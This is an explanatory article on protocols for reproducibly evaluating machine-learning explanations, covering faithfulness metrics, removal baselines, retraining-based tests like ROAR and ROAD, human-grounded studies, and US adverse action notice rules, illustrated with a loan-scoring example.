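# Fixed protocols for reproducible evaluation of explanation quality in machine learning

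## What is an explanation score, and what does reproducing one mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a person can follow. An explanation score is a number that researchers give an explanation so they can compare it with others. It may measure how accurately the explanation reflects the model, how much it changes when the input barely changes, or how well people can use it. The score depends on the model and the explanation, but also on scoring choices that papers often leave unstated.

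Suppose a lender has a trained program, the model $f$, that takes four facts about an applicant (income, debt, recent late payments, and years in the current job) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The four facts are the input, $x$, each of them is a feature, and the probability is the output, $f(x)$. For one applicant the output is 0.32, and the lender requires 0.50, so the applicant gets no loan. A local explanation method is a procedure that takes the model and this application and returns an explanation of the denial. Global methods take the model alone and describe how it behaves over all applicants.

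Many methods return an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its importance to one output. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAP as computing these numbers from Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature joins each possible group of the others, then averages the changes. If the model's average output over all applicants is 0.60 and its output for one applicant is 0.32, the attribution might be −0.20 for debt, −0.09 for late payments, −0.03 for income and +0.04 for years in the job, which add up to the difference of −0.28.

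Gradient-based methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, $\nabla_x f(x)$, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For images, where the features are pixels, researchers usually display the result as a heatmap. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, because small changes around its current value barely affect the output. A gradient attribution and a Shapley attribution of the same denial can therefore differ even when both are computed correctly.

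LIME, the subject of Knab and colleagues' survey, imitates the model with a simple linear one. It generates altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 9,000 less. When the change is meant as advice to the applicant, researchers call this algorithmic recourse. Explanations by example instead show other cases, such as a typical denied applicant or the training cases that most influenced the model.

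### Properties and metrics

A property is a quality that an explanation may have. For instance, faithfulness (which some authors call fidelity or correctness) is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, and stability is how similar the explanations of similar inputs are. A metric is a computable procedure meant to measure a property, and one property can have dozens of metrics.

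One common kind of faithfulness metric removes the feature that the attribution ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. In the loan case, that feature is debt. A program cannot just delete a number from the application, so it substitutes another value, called the removal baseline. Replacing the applicant's debt with the average debt might raise the output from 0.32 to 0.50, for a score of 0.18. Replacing it with zero might raise the output to 0.66, for a score of 0.34, even though the model, the applicant and the explanation are the same. If a paper reports "faithfulness 0.34" without naming the removal baseline, another team can reproduce that number only if it happens to choose the same baseline.

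Real scores vary in the same way. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is about automated interpretability, in which a language model describes what parts of a network respond to and a program scores the descriptions. Choices in the scoring pipeline accounted for most of the variance in those scores. The paper proposes rerunning the evaluation several times while varying one factor, such as the text corpus or the model that writes the descriptions, and computing an intraclass correlation, which measures how well the runs agree. It rates the scores' reliability as poor if the correlation is below 0.50.

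The best-known list of properties is the Co-12. Nauta and colleagues drew its twelve properties from the conceptual literature and grouped them by whether they concern an explanation's content, presentation or user.

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation is true to the model (faithfulness) |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
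| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations (stability) |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it separates this outcome from others: why a denial and not an approval? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether its features, and their interactions, make sense to a person |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
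| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about probability |
| User | Context | Its relevance to the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | Its agreement with what the user already knows or believes (plausibility) |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can influence it |

People confuse correctness and coherence more often than any other pair. If an attribution for the loan denial gave most of the weight to the applicant's postcode, a loan officer might call it a bad explanation. But the model may in fact rely on the postcode, in which case the explanation is correct and the flaw is in the model. The officer cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the flaw is in the explanation or the model.

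Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) revise the list in *Unifying VXAI*. They merge correctness and completeness because they find the two too entangled to measure separately, and they drop controllability and composition because measuring them requires people. They also reject part of the Co-12 account of consistency, which says that two models that give the same outputs for all inputs should receive the same explanations. They argue that two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. So two teams could both report "consistency", apply different tests, and rank the same methods differently.

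They also warn that an explanation can score well on a single property and still be useless. For example, an explanation that highlights a whole image includes everything that matters, and one that names the same concept for every input is perfectly stable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness, stability and human usefulness as separate quantities that can't substitute for one another.

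### Three levels of evaluation

Whether to involve people in the evaluation is a separate choice. Most current taxonomies derive from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. A program computes a proxy metric, a number that researchers take to indicate usefulness, such as the length of an explanation or the change in a model's output after removing a feature. This is still the dominant approach, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had validated, and also acceptable for immature methods or where such experiments would be unethical.

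In human-grounded evaluation, people, usually lay people, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In forward simulation, a participant sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the participant says what would have to change for the output to change. Participants can also choose the better of two explanations, though this measures preference. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used forward simulation, with 200 people predicting a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series. The researchers set the correctness of the explanations at 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance.

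Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in a real application, ideally with the intended users doing the actual task. For the loan model, loan officers could review real denials, with the number of wrongful denials they catch as the outcome. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

The higher levels give more direct evidence of use, but they cost more. Nauta and colleagues also collect several objections of principle to involving people, including that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that accurately report a model's odd reasoning, and that the results of user studies are rarely comparable. The first objection is a strong reason not to use people to judge faithfulness, but a weak reason not to use them to find out whether an explanation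 helps anyone, which no computed metric measures.

### Kinds of reproduction

"Reproducing" a score can mean at least three things: re-running the original code on the original data, writing new code from the published description, or repeating the study on new data or new people. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on the NeurIPS conference's reproducibility programme, sorts these by whether the code and analysis stay the same and whether the data stay the same. The first three columns below give this scheme, and the last two apply it to the loan example and to the parts of a protocol.

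| Term | Code and analysis | Data | In the loan case | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Same | Same | Another team runs the released scripts on the same applications | Released code, data and trained model; random seeds; software versions |
| Robust | Changed | Same | The team writes its own program from the paper | A full written description of the metric and of the explanation method's settings |
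| Replicable | Same | Changed | The same scripts score next year's applications | Rules for selecting cases |
| Generalisable | Changed | Changed | A new program scores another lender's model | A claim precise enough to test elsewhere |

The scheme also applies to studies with people if participants take the place of data, and instructions and questionnaires take the place of code. Replicability then depends on the recruitment rules and the exact study materials. For example, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports an experiment with 221 people in which those who received only an explanation from the AI learned more than those who received minimal feedback. A repetition with 270 people supported every conclusion, with effects of similar size. Such repetitions are rare in the field, as Nava Tintarev said at the seminar that Stumpf, Teso and Daly record in *Explainability in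 Focus*.

Re-running code is the easiest check and the weakest, because it repeats any mistake in the code. Pineau and colleagues therefore see separate value in re-implementing a method from its description. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) re-implements a 2022 method for explaining why an image classifier picks one class over another. One experiment alters pixels according to the explanation, up to a set limit, and records the effect on the model. The 2022 paper gave the limit as 0.001, but its authors told the new team that they had used 0.003. The printed equations for the alteration also contained errors. After these corrections, the main results held with small numerical differences, but the heatmaps did not match. The original authors had reported that the standard methods mark much larger positive areas than negative ones.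 For one such method, Eriksson and colleagues found the reverse in every image they selected. They suspect that the two teams drew the heatmaps differently, but could not confirm this because the paper did not describe the procedure. Re-running the original scripts would probably not have revealed any of these problems.

Replication often depends on details supplied by the original authors, as it did with the missing number. Pineau and colleagues cite a study of 255 machine-learning papers in which 63.5 per cent of the results replicated overall. The figure was 85 per cent when the original authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, so the gap may overstate the effect of their help. It still suggests that papers leave out much of what a second team needs.

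Sometimes the material for a re-run no longer exists or was never public. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, applied the two-by-two scheme to 27 methods for generating counterfactuals. For 18 methods, they could use both the original code and data. For two, they kept the data and wrote new code, and for seven, both the code and the data differed from the original study.

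It remains to say how close two scores must be to count as the same. Ahmed and colleagues avoid a pass mark and report a coefficient of variation with a correction for small samples,

$$CV^* = \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|},$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ their mean and $s^*$ their standard deviation. It is zero when all the scores agree. Because the mean stands in the denominator, the measure becomes very large for scores near zero, so it suits a success rate better than a correlation that may be close to nothing. Ahmed and colleagues also check separately whether each paper's central claim survives. The two checks can part ways: every score may shift a little while the ranking of methods holds, or a tiny shift may reverse a ranking whose leaders were nearly tied.

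### The scale of the problem

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, counting only metrics computed without people, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups of functionally similar ones. Stumpf and colleagues report a preliminary review in which Timo Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. Many of these properties are surely synonyms or overlap, so a reader cannot tell from a property's name what a team measured.

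Evaluation with people is much rarer. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part, and reading them showed that 128, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers, included a human evaluation. Thirteen of the 128 omitted the number of participants.

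The 0.7 per cent is best read as a lower bound, because the search covered only titles and abstracts, and its terms included "user evaluation" and "user experiment" but not "user study". It could therefore miss papers that used only that last phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent. Counts at leading conferences are higher. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method and found that about one in five evaluated it with users, while one in three offered only hand-picked examples. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11 per cent of the papers had user studies, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness and 17 per cent introduced new metrics. The answers matched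 the researchers' own in 88 per cent of a sample of 25. For machine-learning conferences, a share between a tenth and a fifth seems a fairer estimate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44 per cent said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

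### What a protocol fixes

An evaluation protocol is the written set of choices, made before anyone sees the results, that determines how a team produces, scores and compares explanations. Its elements are:

- the property under test and the metric specification;
- the datasets and the trained models;
- the explanation methods and their settings;
- the checks on the metrics, and the rule for combining scores into a ranking;
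- the questions and tasks for participants;
- the recruitment of participants, the control condition and the study procedure;
- any language model that takes the place of participants, with its prompts and settings;
- the claim that the scores are meant to support, and the result that would count against it.

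## What must be fixed about a faithfulness metric?

In the loan example, one faithfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.34 when the removal baseline changed. Two metrics with the same baseline can still rank explanations differently, because they run the model on different altered inputs or combine the results differently. A protocol therefore has to fix the formula as well as the values that go into it.

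### Three metrics that disagree

Faithfulness metrics start from a score $s(x)$, such as the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the input $x$. The metric keeps that class fixed when it scores an altered input. The explanation is either an attribution $\phi$ or a rationale $R$, which is a set of features marked as important but not given individual numbers. Teams often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping its $k$ highest-ranked features.

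Infidelity tests the numbers in an attribution. A program draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the resulting drop in the score with the drop that the attribution predicts:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right].$$

Lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a rationale. For sufficiency, the program keeps only the features in $R$, and for comprehensiveness it removes them and keeps the rest:

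$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning the score barely falls when the model is given only the rationale, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls sharply when the rationale is removed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which every pair of these metrics ranks two explanations in opposite orders. The model has four features, each either 1 or 0. All four are 1 in the input under study, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The full input scores 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. (Dividing everything by 20 would turn the scores into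 probabilities without changing any ranking.)

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here changes one feature at a time, and attribution A consists of exactly the four single-feature drops, so A has a perfect score. A comes last on the other two metrics, where B scores best on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. The rankings reverse because the features interact. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. All nine numbers are exact, so more data or better code would not make the metrics agree. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real models produce such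 reversals, but it does show that the three metrics are not interchangeable.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues write metrics of this kind in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}_\Sigma(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\left[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\right].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation. The distribution $\nu$ generates comparisons $\omega$, each of which pairs the original input $x$ with an altered input $x'$. The assessment rule $\ell$ turns the model's scores on these inputs into a value that is higher when the result favours the explanation. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the values into one number, usually by taking the mean. Together, $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ form the metric specification $\Sigma$.

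To keep the parts separate, the program may not use the model's scores again when it selects the altered inputs, and the assessment may use the model only through $s(x)$ and $s(x')$. The explanation must be used in the comparisons, the assessment or both. A specification counts as a reconstruction of an existing metric only if it also ranks every pair of explanations as that metric does.

Infidelity fits the form as follows:

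1. The program draws $I$ and sets $x' = x - I$. The explanation has no influence on this step.
2. The assessment is $-\left(s(x) - s(x') - \phi^\top(x - x')\right)^2$, the squared gap between the actual and predicted drops, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
3. The aggregation is the mean, which gives $-\text{INFD}$ and therefore the same ranking as infidelity.

Insertion, a popular metric for images, starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance. The score should recover quickly if the order is right. Its reconstruction differs at every step:

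1. The program picks a point in the restoration, takes the set $S$ of pixels restored by then, and sets $x' = x^S$, the blurred copy with those pixels sharp again. The explanation determines which pixels these are.
2. The assessment is simply $s(x')$.
3. The aggregation is a weighted mean over the steps, equivalent to the area under the curve of scores.

Infidelity thus depends on the size of the attribution's numbers, whereas Insertion depends only on their order. Doubling attribution A to (24, 6, 4, 2) would leave its Insertion score unchanged but raise its infidelity from 0 to 39.5, worse than C's. Faithfulness correlation also uses the numbers, but it would still give the doubled attribution a perfect 1 on single-feature removals because correlation ignores scale. A team needs infidelity to check whether the numbers are right, but if only their relative sizes matter, infidelity penalises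 a harmless difference in units.

Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight metrics and sort them into three families. In the correspondence family, an attribution's values should predict or track changes in the score. In the dependence family, disturbing the important features should change the score. In the retained support and invariance family, the important features should sustain the score, or disturbing the other features should leave it unchanged.

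| Family | Metric | Altered input | Favourable result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | A random change to the input | A small gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | A large drop | One comparison |
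| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked regions replaced step by step | Large drops | Mean |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Noise in the top-ranked features | Large changes, up or down | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A small drop | One comparison |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored | High scores | Weighted mean |
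| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise in the remaining features | Small changes, up or down | Mean |

Metrics in the same family can still conflict. Suppose an attribution for a loan denial ranks "years in the current job" first because that feature had a strong effect in the applicant's favour. Disturbing it makes denial more likely. That rise lowers the explanation's comprehensiveness score but raises its score on the prediction gap on important features, which uses the absolute change.

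The assessment rule also varies between papers that use the same metric name. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) computes Insertion and its counterpart, Deletion, for language models by perturbing 5 per cent of the tokens at each of 20 steps. It records how often the predicted class flips instead of how far the probability moves. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 therefore counts as a flip, while a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. The paper notes that one attribution method, Value Zeroing, should in theory be unbeatable when the metric uses probability change, because it measures that change directly, but that it may lose this advantage when the metric uses flips. Counting flips also reverses the direction of Deletion, so that a high score is good, whereas it is bad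 under the usual definition.

The functional covers only attributions and rationales, and only metrics that score a fixed model. Its division into three parts is not unique, since some calculations can be assigned to either the assessment or the aggregation. A protocol should therefore state all three parts together, along with the score $s$ and whether higher or lower values are better.

### The removal baseline

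Deletion removes features in order of importance and adds up the model's outputs along the way. Using the notation of Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, let $u$ be the order of the $d$ features and $\Pi(x, S)$ the input after the removal baseline has replaced the features in $S$. Then

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(\Pi(x, \neg u_{1:i})),$$

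where $u_{1:i}$ is the set of the first $i$ features and $\neg u_{1:i}$ contains all the others. Low Deletion and high Insertion are good. The original versions of the two metrics already used different baselines, with Deletion setting pixels to zero and Insertion starting from a blurred image.

A model with two features can show what the baseline does. Let the score be $-3a - b$, with $a = -0.1$ and $b = -2$, so it starts at $0.3 + 2 = 2.3$. The gradient times input method multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives 0.3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so it ranks $b$ first. A method that uses absolute gradients gets 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so it ranks $a$ first.

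If removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing $a$ lowers the score by 0.3 and removing $b$ lowers it by 2. If it means adding noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each feature rises by 0.5 on average, which lowers the score by 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. The first four rows below give the Deletion curves for these two baselines, and the last two give the curves for replacing each feature with the noise instead of adding it.

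| Removal baseline | Order | Start | After one removal | After both | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | $b$, $a$ | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0 | **0.3** |
| Replace with zero | $a$, $b$ | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Add uniform noise | $a$, $b$ | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | **1.1** |
| Add uniform noise | $b$, $a$ | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Replace with uniform noise | $b$, $a$ | 2.3 | −0.2 | −2.0 | **−2.2** |
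| Replace with uniform noise | $a$, $b$ | 2.3 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

Gradient times input scores best when zeros or uniform noise replace the features, but the absolute gradient scores best when the noise is added to them. "Uniform noise" is therefore too vague a description for a protocol. Picard and colleagues add the noise in their proof but replace pixels with it in their experiments.

They prove that the problem affects linear models in general. With a baseline of zeros, the best order follows the product of weight and input, which is the order that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE produce. With added noise, the best order depends only on the weights, but they state that order backwards, with the largest weight first. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the model's output, so starting with the most negative weight gives the lowest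 Deletion score. The absolute gradient gives that order in the example only because both weights are negative. Their main conclusion still holds, since the best order changes with the baseline.

Experiments support this. Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and computed Deletion on more than 2,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the baseline. The ranking was much more stable for Insertion, which they tested with 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. The baselines included single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies.

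Insertion is not clearly the safer metric, because it begins with an image made entirely of baseline, which resembles nothing in the model's training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each image was by its distance, in the model's internal representation, from the nearest training example. On average, 80 per cent of the Insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, whereas most of the Deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. They infer that, whatever the baseline, Insertion favours the attribution that makes the image familiar again in the fewest steps. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not test the cause separately. On a vision transformer, a different kind of network, Insertion was somewhat less stable across nine baselines and 6,000 explanations.

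Subtracting Deletion from Insertion does not remove the dependence on the baseline. Picard and colleagues tested this difference, which they call Symmetric Relevance Gain, with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking of the methods still changed. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same difference on 1,000 images but computes it with two kinds of perturbation, because earlier work had found the curves sensitive to such settings. Readers can then at least see whether a method's lead depends on the choice of perturbation.

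Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information while keeping the image similar to those the model was trained on, and they found that, among existing baselines, those that do better at one do worse at the other. A generative model can fill the removed region realistically, but it can also put back the information that the metric is meant to remove. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct attribution marks the snow. Deletion then removes that snow, and the generative model paints in more.

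Their own proposal is to optimise an image until it produces zero activation in the model's penultimate layer, and to use that image as the baseline. This achieved a better trade-off than the existing baselines they tested, but it complicates reproduction. Each model needs its own image, and the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best solution, so a second team could end up with a different image. A protocol that uses this baseline should therefore include the finished image.

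A simple, fully described baseline may be the better choice for comparing results. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces all three colour channels of a pixel with the mean colour of the dataset. It specifies the data split used to compute each mean, the random seed for any split the team made itself, and the three numbers it uses for ImageNet. Its Deletion and Insertion curves have 100 steps and include both endpoints. Its faithfulness correlation uses 100 random subsets of 7,526 values each, about 5 per cent of the input. The paper also gives the rule for breaking ties between pixels.

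The mean colour was chosen partly to avoid black, which Integrated Gradients uses as its reference input for measuring importance. In the linear case, when black is zero and removal also means black, Integrated Gradients produces the best possible Deletion order by construction. The mean colour avoids that coincidence, though it may favour some other method. A protocol should therefore name one main baseline and at least one contrasting baseline in advance, and report the ranking under each.

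### Retraining and its substitutes

When the score falls after part of the input is removed, the model may have lost information it was using, or the altered input may be so strange that the output means little. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network could not use it.

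Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). In every training and test image, they replace the pixels that the attribution ranks highest, say the top 30 per cent, with the mean colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The further the accuracy falls, the better the attribution. They repeat the training five times for each attribution method and each share of pixels, and compare the results with those from a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

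A test on artificial data showed the benefit of retraining. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. On photographs, the basic methods they tested, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than the random ranking. VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy estimates, did much better.

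Retraining takes a lot of computing, and it means ROAR scores a different network from the one the attribution explains. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, the retrained network can use the other. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a correct attribution look wrong. Hooker and colleagues address this by testing several removal levels, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last duplicate is gone. That may reveal the redundancy, but it does not show which duplicate the original model used.

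Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good attribution marks the object, so the hole appears on the same side. A retrained network can then infer the answer from the hole's position. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network given only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85 per cent with the full images.

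They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side governs the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the evaluation should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask can be fully recovered from the altered image, which is nearly the case when every removed pixel has the same colour.

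Rong and colleagues hid the mask by filling each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours (one sixth for each direct neighbour, one twelfth for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. With the new filling, the rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so the team dropped the retraining. The resulting metric, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), is computed on the original model and took 33 seconds for one attribution method, against 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

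Agreement between removal orders does not prove that a metric is right, because both orders can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested for such a bias by blurring the attributions. Blurring uses only the attribution itself, so it cannot add information about the model and should not systematically improve a faithfulness score. But across 81 combinations of dataset, attribution map and removal level, two kinds of blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 and 76 cases, and the ROAD result in 76 and 78.

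Removing a solid block of pixels probably lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Scattered holes leave most of an object recognisable, while a solid block can hide it. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from a dataset of bird photographs, using masks that contained no information about the model. Retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. The smoothness of an attribution accounted for between 82 and 95 per cent of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level.

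The counts of 74 to 78 record only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small. Results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive under ROAR, and all the data were images. Even so, the finding casts doubt on any ROAR or ROAD ranking in which the winner also has the smoothest maps. Song and colleagues recommend reporting smoothness next to the score. A team could also score a blurred copy of every attribution. If blurring improves a method's score by as much as its lead over the next method, that lead is weak evidence of faithfulness.

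*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model once, rather than retraining it for every attribution method or not retraining at all. The fine-tuning uses inputs with random parts missing, up to a set share, and the evaluation never removes more than that share. Because the random masks do not come from any attribution, the fine-tuned model cannot learn to infer the class from an attribution's shape. To test the metric, the paper degrades good explanations with increasing amounts of random perturbation, so that the correct ranking is known. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. But random perturbation probably also makes an attribution less smooth, so a metric that favours smooth maps might pass the same test. F-Fidelity also scores a fine-tuned copy instead of the original model, and it adds three settings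 to the protocol: the share of missing input in fine-tuning, the size of the explanation, and the fraction of it to remove.

ROAD is a better default than ROAR for claims about a particular trained model, because it scores that model and needs under 1 per cent as much computation. ROAR suits the claim that the marked features carry information which any network of the same design would need. Applying its results to a single deployed model requires further argument.

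### One specification or several

The simplest way to make scores comparable across papers would be for the field to agree on one specification and require it. This would also prevent researchers from trying eight metrics and reporting only the most flattering. The objection is that no single specification suits every use of an explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues defend the objection by arguing that the metrics disagree because they measure different quantities. In their reconstructions, each metric computes its own quantity exactly, as the four-feature case illustrates. Research therefore cannot resolve the disagreement by finding the most accurate metric and discarding the others, as it could if they were all imperfect measurements of one agreed quantity. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers share a general idea of faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour, but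 that this idea does not specify what a given explanation says about that behaviour.

Suppose a lender's model denies anyone who has either high debt or recent late payments, and an applicant has both. The explanation is "debt". If this means that debt was enough for a denial, it is true, and its sufficiency score is perfect. But it is false if it means that the denial depended on debt, because the late payments would have led to a denial anyway, and its comprehensiveness score is zero. Requiring one of the two metrics everywhere would impose one meaning on every such explanation, even when its readers need the other.

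Shanklin and colleagues reply that three kinds of reason can narrow the choice of metric, so this argument need not let every team choose the one it likes. Explanatory reasons come from the form of the explanation and the question it answers. Institutional reasons come from rules about what the explanation must disclose, and normative reasons come from the purposes of that disclosure. The reply is only as strong as the reasons available in a given setting, and a team could invent reasons after seeing which metric favours its method. The reply is much more convincing if the team records its reasons with the specification, before it has any scores.

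Their test case is the adverse action notice. When a US lender turns down an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to give the applicant the principal reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation under the Act, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system made the decision, the notice may name only factors in that system, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant.

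Under these rules, the evaluation has to use the lender's real model, which counts against ROAR, and a plausible factor that the model does not score can never be a correct reason. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three amendments that took effect in July 2026. They concern unintended discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, and none of them changes the rules on notices.

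The interpretation does not fix the number of reasons, though it states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The interpretation also does not require any one method of selecting reasons. In the CFPB's two examples, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but the interpretation does not define the phrase.

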